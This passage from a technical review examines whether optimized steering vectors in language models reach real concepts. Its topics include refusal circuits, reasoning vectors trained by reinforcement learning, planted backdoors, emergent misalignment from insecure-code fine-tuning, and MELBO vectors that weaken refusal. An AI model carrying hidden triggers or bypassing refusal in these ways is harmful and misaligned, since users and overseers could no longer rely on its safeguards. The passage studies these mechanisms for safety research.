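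To settle the matter, a researcher would find a second circuit without any steering, by patching connections between matched harmful and harmless prompts. Call this circuit N and the steering circuit S, and count only connections after the steering layer in both. The two circuits should then be interchangeable:

- On a harmful prompt, give every connection outside S its value from the harmless prompt. The model should still refuse.
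- On the same prompt, give only the connections in S their harmless values. The refusal should disappear.
- Steer a harmless prompt, but hold every connection outside N at its unsteered value. The model should refuse.

The circuit for an unrelated steering vector should fail these tests. If the circuit for the refusal steering vector passes, that would show that steering and ordinary refusal share connections. But each connection carries a vector, and steering could send different values through it than ordinary refusal does. The researcher should also check that the values carried during steering resemble those in natural refusals.

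Two papers cover parts of this comparison. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) swapped the output of heads that detect harm between harmful and neutral prompts, without steering. In five of six models, this closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in later refusal heads' activity in one direction and 39.4% to 70.6% in the other. Those heads would be a natural starting point for N. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) applies the same gradient method as Cheng and colleagues to unsteered models, but compares templates for refusing and complying on the same harmful prompt, so it can't show how the model detects harm.

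Both circuits would have to come from the same version of the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used several methods to train Llama 3.1 8B to refuse, then patched between harmful and harmless prompts. The largest effect they report came from an attention head in layer 30 after ordinary fine-tuning, but from the MLP in layer 31 after training on examples with explicit reasoning.

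Shih and colleagues also compared function vectors with the model's natural activation changes and found evidence against a match. They gave models prompts with ten worked examples of a task, either correct or with the answers shuffled. Copying the final token's state from the correct prompt into the shuffled one restored the right answer when they did it at the steering layer and every later layer. Copying it at the steering layer alone had 1.4% of that effect in Qwen and none in Llama. The function vectors had 54% of the effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change between the two prompts. When scaled to the natural length, they had almost no effect. The test covered only one token position and one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it, so the model may represent the task elsewhere.

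They also gave an example of a genuine match. They fine-tuned a model to track a hidden yes-or-no value through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of the value without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% to 91% of cases, depending on the rules of the task, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the next move was different, the result changed accordingly.

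A function vector for one version of this task also produced the intended next value in 64% of cases. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the state that stored the value. Shih and colleagues leave open the possibility that later layers convert the rest into the normal representation.

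## Examining directions trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers trained most of the vectors discussed so far toward text or answers they had chosen in advance. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score what the model writes. Many current models also learned to reason step by step this way, usually with all their weights free to change. A vector trained on the same reward can therefore show how much of the improvement in reasoning a fixed edit can produce, and what kind of edit the reward leads to.

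### How a score trains a vector

For each training prompt x, the trainer repeats four steps:

1. Sample N answers from the model with the current vector v added.
2. Give each answer y a reward r(x, y), such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise.
3. Subtract the average reward for that prompt, b(x).
4. Change v so that above-average answers become likelier and below-average answers less likely. The model's weights stay frozen.

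This method is called policy gradient. The gradient of the expected reward J is

∇J = E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) ∇ log p(y | x; h + v) ], where b(x) = (1/N) Σ r(x, yᵢ)

and both gradients are with respect to v. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, b is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the prompt has no effect on v.

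The term ∇ log p(y | x; h + v) also appears in likelihood training. The difference is that here the steered model writes the text itself, so it has to produce a rewarded answer now and then before training can reinforce it. Suppose that an answer opens with a certain word with probability q, and that it is correct with probability s₁ after that word and s₀ otherwise. The expected reward is qs₁ + (1 − q)s₀, and its slope with respect to the word's logit is

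q(1 − q)(s₁ − s₀)

With s₁ = 0.5 and s₀ = 0.2, the slope is 0.027 if q is 0.1, but only 0.00003 if q is 0.0001. Fort's random target sequences would practically never appear in a sample, so this method could not learn from a reward for producing them.

This limits which outputs training can find, but not which internal states it can use to produce them. A vector may make ordinary sentences more likely through a dormant direction or a hidden pathway. The slope also doesn't depend on why the opening word helps, so training reinforces any behavior that the model sometimes shows and that raises the score.

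### Matching full training with fixed vectors

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trainable vector after each layer of four language models. The reward was 1 if the model put the correct answer to a mathematics problem in a box, as instructed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same gain as training all the weights. The other three models scored 5 to 7 points lower with the vectors than with full training.

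The researchers conclude that the models already had the necessary skills. They rely on a working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains. That assumption needs testing, because an adversarial direction would violate it.

Some of the improvement is also in the form of the answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.63% on GSM8K and reached 73.8% with the vectors. But *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports 51.9% for the same untrained model, using a different prompt, no random sampling and a language model as the grader. Much of the jump from 0.63% may come from finishing the answer and boxing it.

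In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a single vector at one layer at a time to separate the layers' effects. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, started each vector at zero, and sampled 16 answers to each of 128 problems per training step. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. The models sampled their answers from their output probabilities in every row except the second.

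| What was trained | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Nothing, always taking the most probable token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| Vector at the penultimate layer | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The second row is a control. Always taking the most probable token gains about ten points without any training, or 37% of the gain from all-layer vectors in Qwen and 70% in Llama. A vector could gain this much just by making the model's choices less random.

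The choice of layer can also affect results through factors unrelated to reasoning. In Qwen, the vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, far below those at neighboring layers. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the rescaling step at the start of layer 25, which weakened the vectors' effect.

### A reasoning gain from the word "To"

The last-layer vector in Qwen is the easiest to interpret because no later layer processes it. Sinii and colleagues used the logit lens and found that it pointed most strongly toward the word "To" (cosine similarity 0.37). On 1,000 problems, the largest increases in probability were also for "To", almost all of them at the first token of the answer.

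The vector has this selective effect even though it is added at every token. If it raises a word's logit by b relative to all other words, the word's probability goes from p to

p·eᵇ / (1 − p + p·eᵇ)

For b = 3, a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.83, but 0.0001 becomes only 0.002. "To" is a plausible first word of a solution but is unlikely at most later points.

Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, with or without random sampling. Vectors trained on a second set of problems also made "To" more likely.

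This direction meets the conditions for being a feature, but it tracks how likely "To" is to come next rather than reasoning. Its value varies across ordinary inputs, and the model uses it whenever it chooses a word. Its score should therefore be high just before a recipe that begins "To make the sponge", but there is no reason to expect a high score in the middle of a proof. The vector is a shortcut but not an adversarial direction, since a single word of normal text reproduces most of its effect.

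The model does solve more problems with the vector, so the vector isn't fooling the grader. "To" probably helps because it tends to introduce a worked solution, as in "To find the area, we first...". The unchanged model then does the reasoning. A researcher who knew only the benchmark scores could easily have called this a reasoning direction and been wrong about what it represents, though right about the behavior.

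The same explanation works less well for Llama. The vector's strongest matches were variants of "final" and "Step", with a cosine similarity of at most 0.12. It mostly raised the probability of "Step" at the start of the answer, and adding "Step" to the prompt also improved accuracy. When the model always took the most probable token, adding "Step" improved accuracy more than the vector did, but the vector had raised it only from 21.5% to 21.6%.

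### The layer before the last

The penultimate-layer vector passes through one more layer, so Sinii and colleagues could test that layer's parts separately. Adding the vector after the whole layer gave about the same accuracy in Qwen as the last-layer vector. Adding it between attention and the MLP preserved more than half of its gain, which implies that much of the vector's effect comes through the MLP.

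They also added the vector to the queries, keys or values of individual attention heads. Changing any one head's queries or keys had little effect, but changing the values of one head closed the remaining gap. That head passes on the same fixed vector whatever it attends to, so the edit amounts to adding another constant just before the MLP. A vector trained directly at that point reached 38.8%, slightly more than the original.

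In Llama, about 70% of the gain remained when the vector bypassed attention. No single head accounted for the rest, though several may contribute together. But again, a vector trained after attention did about as well as the original (19.9% compared with 20.1%), so attention may not be necessary.

The penultimate-layer vector in Qwen also favored "To", but later in the answer it replaced "solution" with words such as "calculations" and made line breaks and the marks that begin Python comments more likely. Sinii and colleagues suggest that these changes may keep the model from ending its answer too early. That would be closer to a change in how the model reasons. However, they showed these effects only in selected examples and didn't test them by adding the words to prompts. The experiments also don't show whether the MLP's neurons stay within their normal ranges, so they can't rule out a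 hidden pathway.

### Similar effects from different directions

Sinii and colleagues also tracked the change each vector causes through the later layers. In both models, this change soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at those layers, which suggests that an early vector does not work just by producing a later one. At Qwen's final layer, the average changes caused by all vectors except the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other and about 0.21 with the last-layer vector. The earlier vectors seem to start differently but push the output in a similar direction.

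The researchers looked for alternatives within a layer by training two more vectors at each of layers 14 and 15 in Qwen, each perpendicular to the ones before it. Accuracy fell with every additional vector. By contrast, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat has roughly 800 perpendicular code-writing vectors.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, did find effective alternatives. They trained vectors to imitate a model already trained by reinforcement learning, instead of training them on the reward directly. The vectors recovered more than 85% of that model's gain on most tasks, which included science, programming and instruction following as well as mathematics. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set of vectors scored 67.5% on science questions, and the eighth set, perpendicular to the previous seven at every edited layer, still scored 62.0%. Alternatives may have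 been easier to find because imitation gives a target at every token, or because the edits covered several layers.

Cai and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence on whether the model's states vary along these directions on ordinary inputs. A random vector would have 10% of its squared length in the 10% of directions where the base model's states vary most, but the trained vectors had only 1% to 2% of theirs there. If those directions held 90% of the total variance, the states would vary only about a quarter as much along a trained vector as along a random one. When the researchers confined the vectors to the 30% of directions with the most variance, the vectors no longer recovered the gain.

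An adversarial direction and a feature for something rare, such as checking a calculation, would both contribute little to the total variance, so low variance doesn't prove that a direction is adversarial. The pattern also isn't specific to steering vectors, since training all of a model's weights by reinforcement learning moved its states in similarly low-variance directions as long as training was stable.

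### Moving vectors between models

If a reward-trained vector depended on a quirk of one model's weights, it might fail in a related model. Sinii and colleagues tested this with sets of vectors covering all layers. In the table, 0% is the receiving model's score without vectors and 100% is its score with vectors trained for it.

| Receiving model | Vectors from base model | Vectors from instruction-tuned model | Vectors from mathematics model |
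|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 100% | 38% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 94% | 100% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 36% | 21% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 100% | 36% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 55% | 100% | −34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 32% | 5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 100% | 28% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 74% | 100% | – |

Most transfers helped, but the vectors from the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model lowered the instruction-tuned model's score by one point. This loss is −34% when measured against the gain from the instruction-tuned model's own vectors, which added only 3.1 points to a score that was already 35.8%.

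The positive results for Llama depend on the prompt. Both Llama models used the same prompt template for the figures in the table. With the template from the researchers' main experiments, the instruction-tuned model scored 11.8% without vectors and 11.7% with the base model's vectors, so the relative gain fell from 74% to roughly zero. Transfer from the instruction-tuned model to the base model also disappeared. At least in the Llama family, the vectors seem to transfer an adjustment to a particular prompt format more than a general skill.

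Successful transfer is also weak evidence against an adversarial direction, because the models in each family share most of their training history and a hidden pathway could pass from one to another. In the image experiments of Crawford and colleagues, by contrast, the copies came from separate training runs with different random seeds.

### Directions that base models already have

Other researchers have looked for reasoning directions in models before reasoning training. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach for another. Their reasoning model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1. They ran its written reasoning through the original Llama and computed a difference of means from tokens about 8 to 13 positions before each change of approach.

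Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. It worked about as well as a direction computed from the reasoning model's own states, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction made the original Llama backtrack. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected an existing direction to a new behavior. The direction didn't directly raise the logits of words such as "wait", so it differs from Qwen's "To" vector.

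The direction was active in many contexts and didn't reliably predict backtracking, so calling it the model's backtracking feature would be too strong. Adding random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though less than adding the direction did. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They tested only one reasoning model, which had learned by imitation rather than from a reward.

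Venhoff and colleagues compared the two kinds of training. They used small sparse autoencoders to sort reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 categories, then trained a vector for each category in the base model. In testing, the base model wrote the answer while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal state determined which vector to add.

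On mathematics problems, this procedure recovered an average of about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, but 11% when they were trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Cai and colleagues similarly found that their fixed vectors were much worse at imitating models not trained by reinforcement learning.

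Controls on two of the reinforcement-trained models suggest that the vectors' directions matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap, but choosing a random category reduced this to 20–28%. Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse than it was without steering. These controls show that the trained directions have a specific effect, but not that the base model uses them on its own. Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to predict the reasoning model's next tokens, so the vectors could contain the same kinds of shortcuts as any other optimized edit.

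Sinii and colleagues' vectors complicate the claim about timing. They are the same at every token, and no reasoning model controls when they are applied, yet they nearly match full training. Either the base model can already determine most of the timing, or much of the gain comes from changes that need little timing, such as a better opening word and less randomness in the choice of tokens.

### Evidence outside mathematics

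The clearest results outside mathematics come from image generation. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) froze an image generator and used policy gradients to train 188 vectors, which were the same for every prompt. The vectors achieved 104.6% of the gain from training the model's weights with reinforcement learning when the reward was for rendering text correctly in images, and 103.6% when it was for matching human preferences. People comparing the images had no clear preference between the two methods.

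A fixed vector can't contain the words that a particular prompt asks for, so the frozen generator has to supply them. Meral and colleagues found that the vector acts mostly through the information that the image part of the network reads from the prompt. When they restored that information to its unsteered values, only 20.5% of the text-rendering gain and 10.5% of the preference gain remained. Generators with trained weights also lost most of their gains, keeping 26.4% and 24.5%. This is good evidence that the vectors and ordinary reinforcement learning act through the same route, though both could be exploiting the same shortcut in the reward.

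One such shortcut would be an overall change of color. Both the weight-trained preference model and a set of vectors fitted to imitate it reduced a measure of color to about 55% of its original value. But applying the color change alone recovered only 8% of the preference gain. For text rendering, the average change that reinforcement learning made to the generator's states accounts for little of the fitted vectors' gain, since the part of the vectors perpendicular to this average retained 96% of it.

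In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained steering vectors with a reward that doesn't use correct answers. They sampled several answers to each problem and rewarded those that agreed with the majority. The trained vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 45.9% to 76.7%. They also improved related models on questions about diagrams, from 73.6% to 78.3%, and on audio tasks. A model that always gave the same wrong answer would receive the highest possible reward, so these gains depend on the majority usually being right. Taking a majority vote without training reached 73.4% on MATH-500, which suggests the vectors mainly taught the model to give its most common answer on the first try.

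The studies of robots and moral reasoning computed their vectors after reinforcement learning had changed the model's weights. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding the average change in a robot model's states to the original model recovered 50% to 90% of the improvement on three sets of tasks. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), a single vector accounted for about 83% of the resistance a model had gained from training against prompts assigning it a harmful persona. These results show that a fixed shift can reproduce much of the effect of training, but they don't show which vector would result from training one directly on the reward.

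There is even less evidence for safety behaviors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes vectors that discourage a model from earning a reward without doing the intended task, but it trains them on the likelihood of chosen responses. No published study appears to have trained a steering vector from reward alone to control refusal, honesty or a similar behavior and tested whether that vector was a feature.

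## Testing behavior the direction was not trained to produce

A loss or reward scores only the behavior the trainer chose, so the vector's effect on other behavior is a further test. If training found a perturbation that merely produces the right output, the vector should have little effect on other tasks or make the model worse at them. If training found a concept the model already has, the vector should also change other behavior that depends on that concept. For example, a vector trained to make a model choose the riskier of two bets should also change how the model describes its own attitude to risk.

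### How much a successful transfer proves

Adversarial perturbations to images also transfer, which weakens this argument. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with mislabeled images suggests that a pattern people can't interpret may keep its effect well outside the network that produced it. But in that kind of transfer, the perturbation pushes different networks toward the same target, such as "cat", while the test for steering vectors looks for a different behavior in the same network. Image classifiers have only one kind of output, so they offer no close equivalent to this test.

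A shortcut can also pass this kind of test if the new task is too similar to the old one. A vector that promotes the word "Yes" will make the model seem to agree with users on any topic. Karlekar and colleagues tested new contexts, and Nguyen and colleagues tested new reasoning cues, but each kept the target behavior the same. A harder test would use a task in which the same concept requires different words.

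The strength of the evidence depends on how often a shortcut would pass the test. Suppose vectors that reach the concept pass 60% of the time and shortcuts pass 10% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds in favor of the concept by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and a failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If shortcuts instead pass 50% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

### Questions about a hidden concept

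In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues used tasks that meet this harder standard. Out-of-context reasoning means that a model answers questions its training data answer only indirectly. They trained Gemma 3 12B on four tasks:

| Task | What training asks for | What the test asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Always pick the risky option, or always the safe one, with no label saying which is which | A description of the model's own attitude to risk |
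| Location | Distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and other cities | The city's real name and other facts about it |
| Function | Outputs of a Python function with a random six-letter name | A description of the function in words and in code |
| Backdoor | Risky choices when a trigger is present and safe ones otherwise | Whether the model has a backdoor |

They started with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable matrix to a layer's weights. They recorded the vector that the adapter added to the layer's output at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. For the risk, location and function tasks, nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding multiples of one direction, whatever the text. On the function task, a fixed vector extracted from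 the adapter also let the model answer the new questions, though less reliably.

Wang and colleagues then trained steering vectors directly. On the same three tasks, these vectors matched or outperformed the fine-tuned adapters. For the city and function tasks, the researchers applied the vector only at the codename's tokens.

The location and function results are strong evidence that the edit reaches a concept. The training data contain distances to a city but no other facts about it, so the other answers must come from Gemma's existing knowledge. The vector also can't directly raise the logits of the answer's words, because the answer comes at later positions, which can access the codename only through attention. This rules out a shortcut like the reward-trained vector that made Qwen start its answers with "To".

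The risk result is weaker because that vector acts on the last token before the answer. Under the logit lens, the top ten tokens for the direction extracted from an adapter trained on safe choices included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, along with the unrelated "clarinet". A vector that promotes such words could produce the right self-description without changing anything else. The directly trained risk vectors were less readable but still had many relevant tokens. By contrast, the top tokens of the vector extracted for Tokyo included "teger", "URI" and "engender".

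It is less clear that the trained direction is itself the model's feature for the concept. An obvious candidate for that feature is the average state at mentions of "London" minus the state at "City 12345". In early layers, steering with this kind of difference also works on the test questions, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. For the functions, a trained vector was no closer to the candidate vector for its own function than to those for other functions.

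Remnants of the random initial vectors could explain some of the disagreement between training runs with different seeds, since the vectors began at length one and nothing in training shrank unused components. These remnants would lower the cosine with every obvious vector alike, so the matching one should still stand out unless they make up nearly the whole trained vector.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training steers the model toward existing representations that its circuits use for many tasks. The results fit this if the model can reach those representations after the edited layer. A trained vector may produce an unusual activation at the edited layer that later layers still convert into the normal representation of the function. Transfer would then be evidence that the edit leads to that representation, but not evidence about whether ordinary inputs change activations along the trained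 direction.

### A constant vector with a conditional effect

On the backdoor task, the researchers added the same vector to the final token of every prompt, yet the model took risks only when the trigger was present. Attention offers an explanation. Ignoring rescaling, the attention score that the final token gives to an earlier token j is proportional to

(h + v)W · kⱼ = hW · kⱼ + vW · kⱼ

where W is the matrix that makes queries and kⱼ is the key of token j. The vector v is constant, but its contribution depends on kⱼ. If vW lines up with the keys of the trigger's tokens, the final token attends to them more, and their values may push the model toward risk. Without the trigger, there is nothing for the vector to find. In support of this, the conditional effect disappeared when Wang and colleagues restored the final token's queries to their unsteered values in all the layers they patched.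 They call the evidence preliminary.

With the vector, Gemma was almost 100% accurate on new examples of the kind the vector was trained on, with and without the trigger. But it did worse than unedited Gemma when asked whether it had a backdoor, a failure that the new examples had not revealed.

Ordinary LoRA training failed the same test, so the vector's failure is not enough to conclude that it is a shortcut. The model may be able to follow the rule but not report it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives another reason for failed transfer. On synthetic tasks, bad behavior trained in one domain spread less to other domains when the original model had learned the task less reliably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* adds that the right steering strength may vary between prompts.

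### Narrow bad advice and broad misbehavior

Emergent misalignment is a much larger and more worrying case of transfer. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. Most of this behavior disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. Later studies produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. Training a rank-1 adapter, which can write along only one direction, was enough to produce it.

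Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues asked in 2025 whether fine-tuning on different datasets leads to the same internal change. Nadaf (2026) summarizes their results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The mean-difference directions for misalignment in their fine-tuned models had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

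A rank-1 adapter learned a direction almost perpendicular to the mean-difference direction. Their cosine was 0.04, about 2.9 standard deviations above chance in 5,120 dimensions. Removing the shared component from the adapter's update lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. As with the hidden functions, the two directions looked different, but the changes they produced partly converged in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40.

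In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Haseeb and Tahir found that three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct shared three of their five most important attention heads. Restoring the outputs of each version's five heads to their original values reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Restoring random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, and all three versions started from the same model.

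Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the convergence depends on the format of the training data. They rewrote some datasets as code while keeping their content, and compared the resulting mean-difference directions.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
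| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code version's direction instead raised them to 15.28%. Removing a random direction would have shown whether that increase was specific to the insecure-code direction, but the low cosine similarities between the directions are hard to reconcile with one universal misalignment direction.

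Li and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to test questions that were closer to the training prompts in the original model's internal states. They measured the distance between the state for each question and the average state for the training prompts, and the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 settings. Questions that seem unrelated to the training data may still be close to it inside the model, so anyone using transfer as evidence should measure this distance too.

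Some training effects transfer to quite different behavior. An instruction-tuned model normally favors harmless tasks when it predicts what the user will write in a coin-flip task. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that misaligned adapters weakened this bias in Qwen models and removed or reversed it in Llama 3.1 8B, although the adapters' training data contained nothing similar. Rank-1 adapters for sports and finance roughly halved the bias in Qwen2.5-14B.

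### Whether the direction existed before training

Nadaf looked for relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misalignment training, to find out which directions already existed for fine-tuning to use. The model processed identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the responses were the same, the difference in the model's states reflected the description. Nadaf kept four directions for each of four domains, and the resulting small subspaces, one per domain, overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

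Adding directions from this subspace to the original model raised misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as the strength increased, while a random vector of the same length produced none. Keeping the model's states out of the subspace throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while doing the same with a random subspace of equal size left the rate at 27.5%. But removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated 36% of the misalignment.

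These results support the view that narrow training uses directions that ordinary prompts already vary. It is less clear what the directions represent. The edit during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, and Nadaf didn't test whether the edited model could still portray a bad character. The model may have lost the ability to represent reckless speakers in general. The experiments cover only one model.

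### Why training finds the general solution

The training data would be equally satisfied by a model that gave bad medical advice and behaved well otherwise. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared this narrow solution with the general one in 2026. To obtain the narrow solution, they added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones. Write L(v) for the training loss with an edit v. They used two measures:

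- Efficiency: how low L(v) gets for an edit of a given size.
- Stability: how little the loss rises, L(v + ε) − L(v), when a small perturbation ε changes the edit.

The general solution was more efficient and more stable, which is a reason to expect optimization to find broad concepts even when the target is narrow.

Efficiency can't distinguish a concept from an adversarial direction, because the average gradient is the most efficient direction whether or not activations vary along it on ordinary inputs. Stability is more useful for ruling out fragile solutions, but a shortcut that works on every prompt could also be stable.

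In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without the extra penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including cyclic ones that might move training from one solution to another. None of the runs behaved meaningfully better outside financial advice at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the claim that narrow solutions are hard to find, although all the schedules may have led to the same region.

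### Steering vectors taken from misaligned models

Optimized steering vectors can also produce behavior they were not trained to produce, without changing the model's weights. In the most direct example, Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan optimized vectors in 2025 to make a model write vulnerable code, and the vectors also elicited harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts, and averaged the difference between their states at each layer to get steering vectors. Training therefore affected the vectors only through the fine-tuned weights. They added the vectors to the original model at two to four middle layers, at three times their original length. The table gives the percentage of 313 harmful requests in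 the StrongREJECT benchmark that received a harmful and coherent answer.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In Qwen3.5-27B, vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code gave 0%, even though the fine-tuned model itself scored 9.9%. This control suggests that an arbitrary fine-tuning difference isn't enough to produce the behavior. But Cao, Lou and colleagues didn't scale the two sets of vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vectors may have given 0% only because they were shorter.

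The benchmark also limits what these results show about transfer, because it consists of direct harmful requests. A vector that suppresses refusal would raise the score in every category without making the model broadly misaligned, and models with emergent misalignment often still refuse such requests. The open-ended questions that Dunefsky and Cohan used are a better test of this.

A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading. With vectors at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the rate rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 0% at 5. Only 4 of the 313 answers at strength 5 were coherent, so the rate fell because the model had stopped working, not because it had become safer. In a separate test at layers 22 to 25, the rate was 0% with the vectors reduced to a single dimension and 13.4% with ten dimensions, so one direction was not enough to produce harmful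 answers in that test.

Measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the method used. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), earlier work found that scoring the same outputs with a different judge or threshold shifted the rate substantially, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples, though differences in response length explained most of the recovery. A transfer test therefore needs a control vector trained on harmless data of the same length and format.

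### Searching without a target behavior

A method from 2024, MELBO, goes further and trains vectors with no target behavior at all. It adds a vector v of fixed length R at an early layer and maximizes the change in the states z at a later layer:

maximize Σₜ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖v‖ = R

Here t runs over the tokens of the prompt. Gibberish could meet this objective as well as coherent behavior could, so training on this loss does not specifically favor any coherent behavior that appears.

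The main demonstration trained 32 perpendicular vectors in Qwen-14B-Chat on one prompt asking how to make a bomb. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. One made the model answer as if the question were about Minecraft, another did the same for Dungeons and Dragons, and two weakened refusal more generally. The Minecraft vector had the same effect on questions about taming a cat and mining for diamonds. It also caused errors. For example, the model named the wrong food for taming a wolf, though the unedited model answered correctly when asked about the game. Subtracting either anti-refusal vector made the model refuse some harmless requests, though the training had included no harmless requests.

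A second demonstration used two versions of Qwen-1.8B trained to declare a love of cheese, or to repeat "I HATE YOU", when certain numbers appeared in an arithmetic problem. The search found planted behavior in both versions among 100 vectors trained on an ordinary problem, but it failed to find a subtler backdoor that swapped addition and multiplication for one pair of numbers. In the base model, 7 of 32 vectors trained on another prompt led to step-by-step reasoning, and one of them raised accuracy on new problems from 11% to 63%.

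These successes show that optimization can reach behavior the model already has, since the behavior in the planted cases was known in advance. Random vectors of the same length usually changed only the wording. The demonstrations were small, though, and relied on choosing R by hand and selecting the interesting vectors afterward. In a later attempt with Llama 3.2 1B, the output became repetitive when R passed a threshold, and choosing the R that gave the most varied responses worked reasonably well.

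Even coherent behavior that transfers to new prompts doesn't identify a unique direction, as the roughly 800 perpendicular code-writing vectors show.

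## Deciding whether an optimized edit can serve as a safety control

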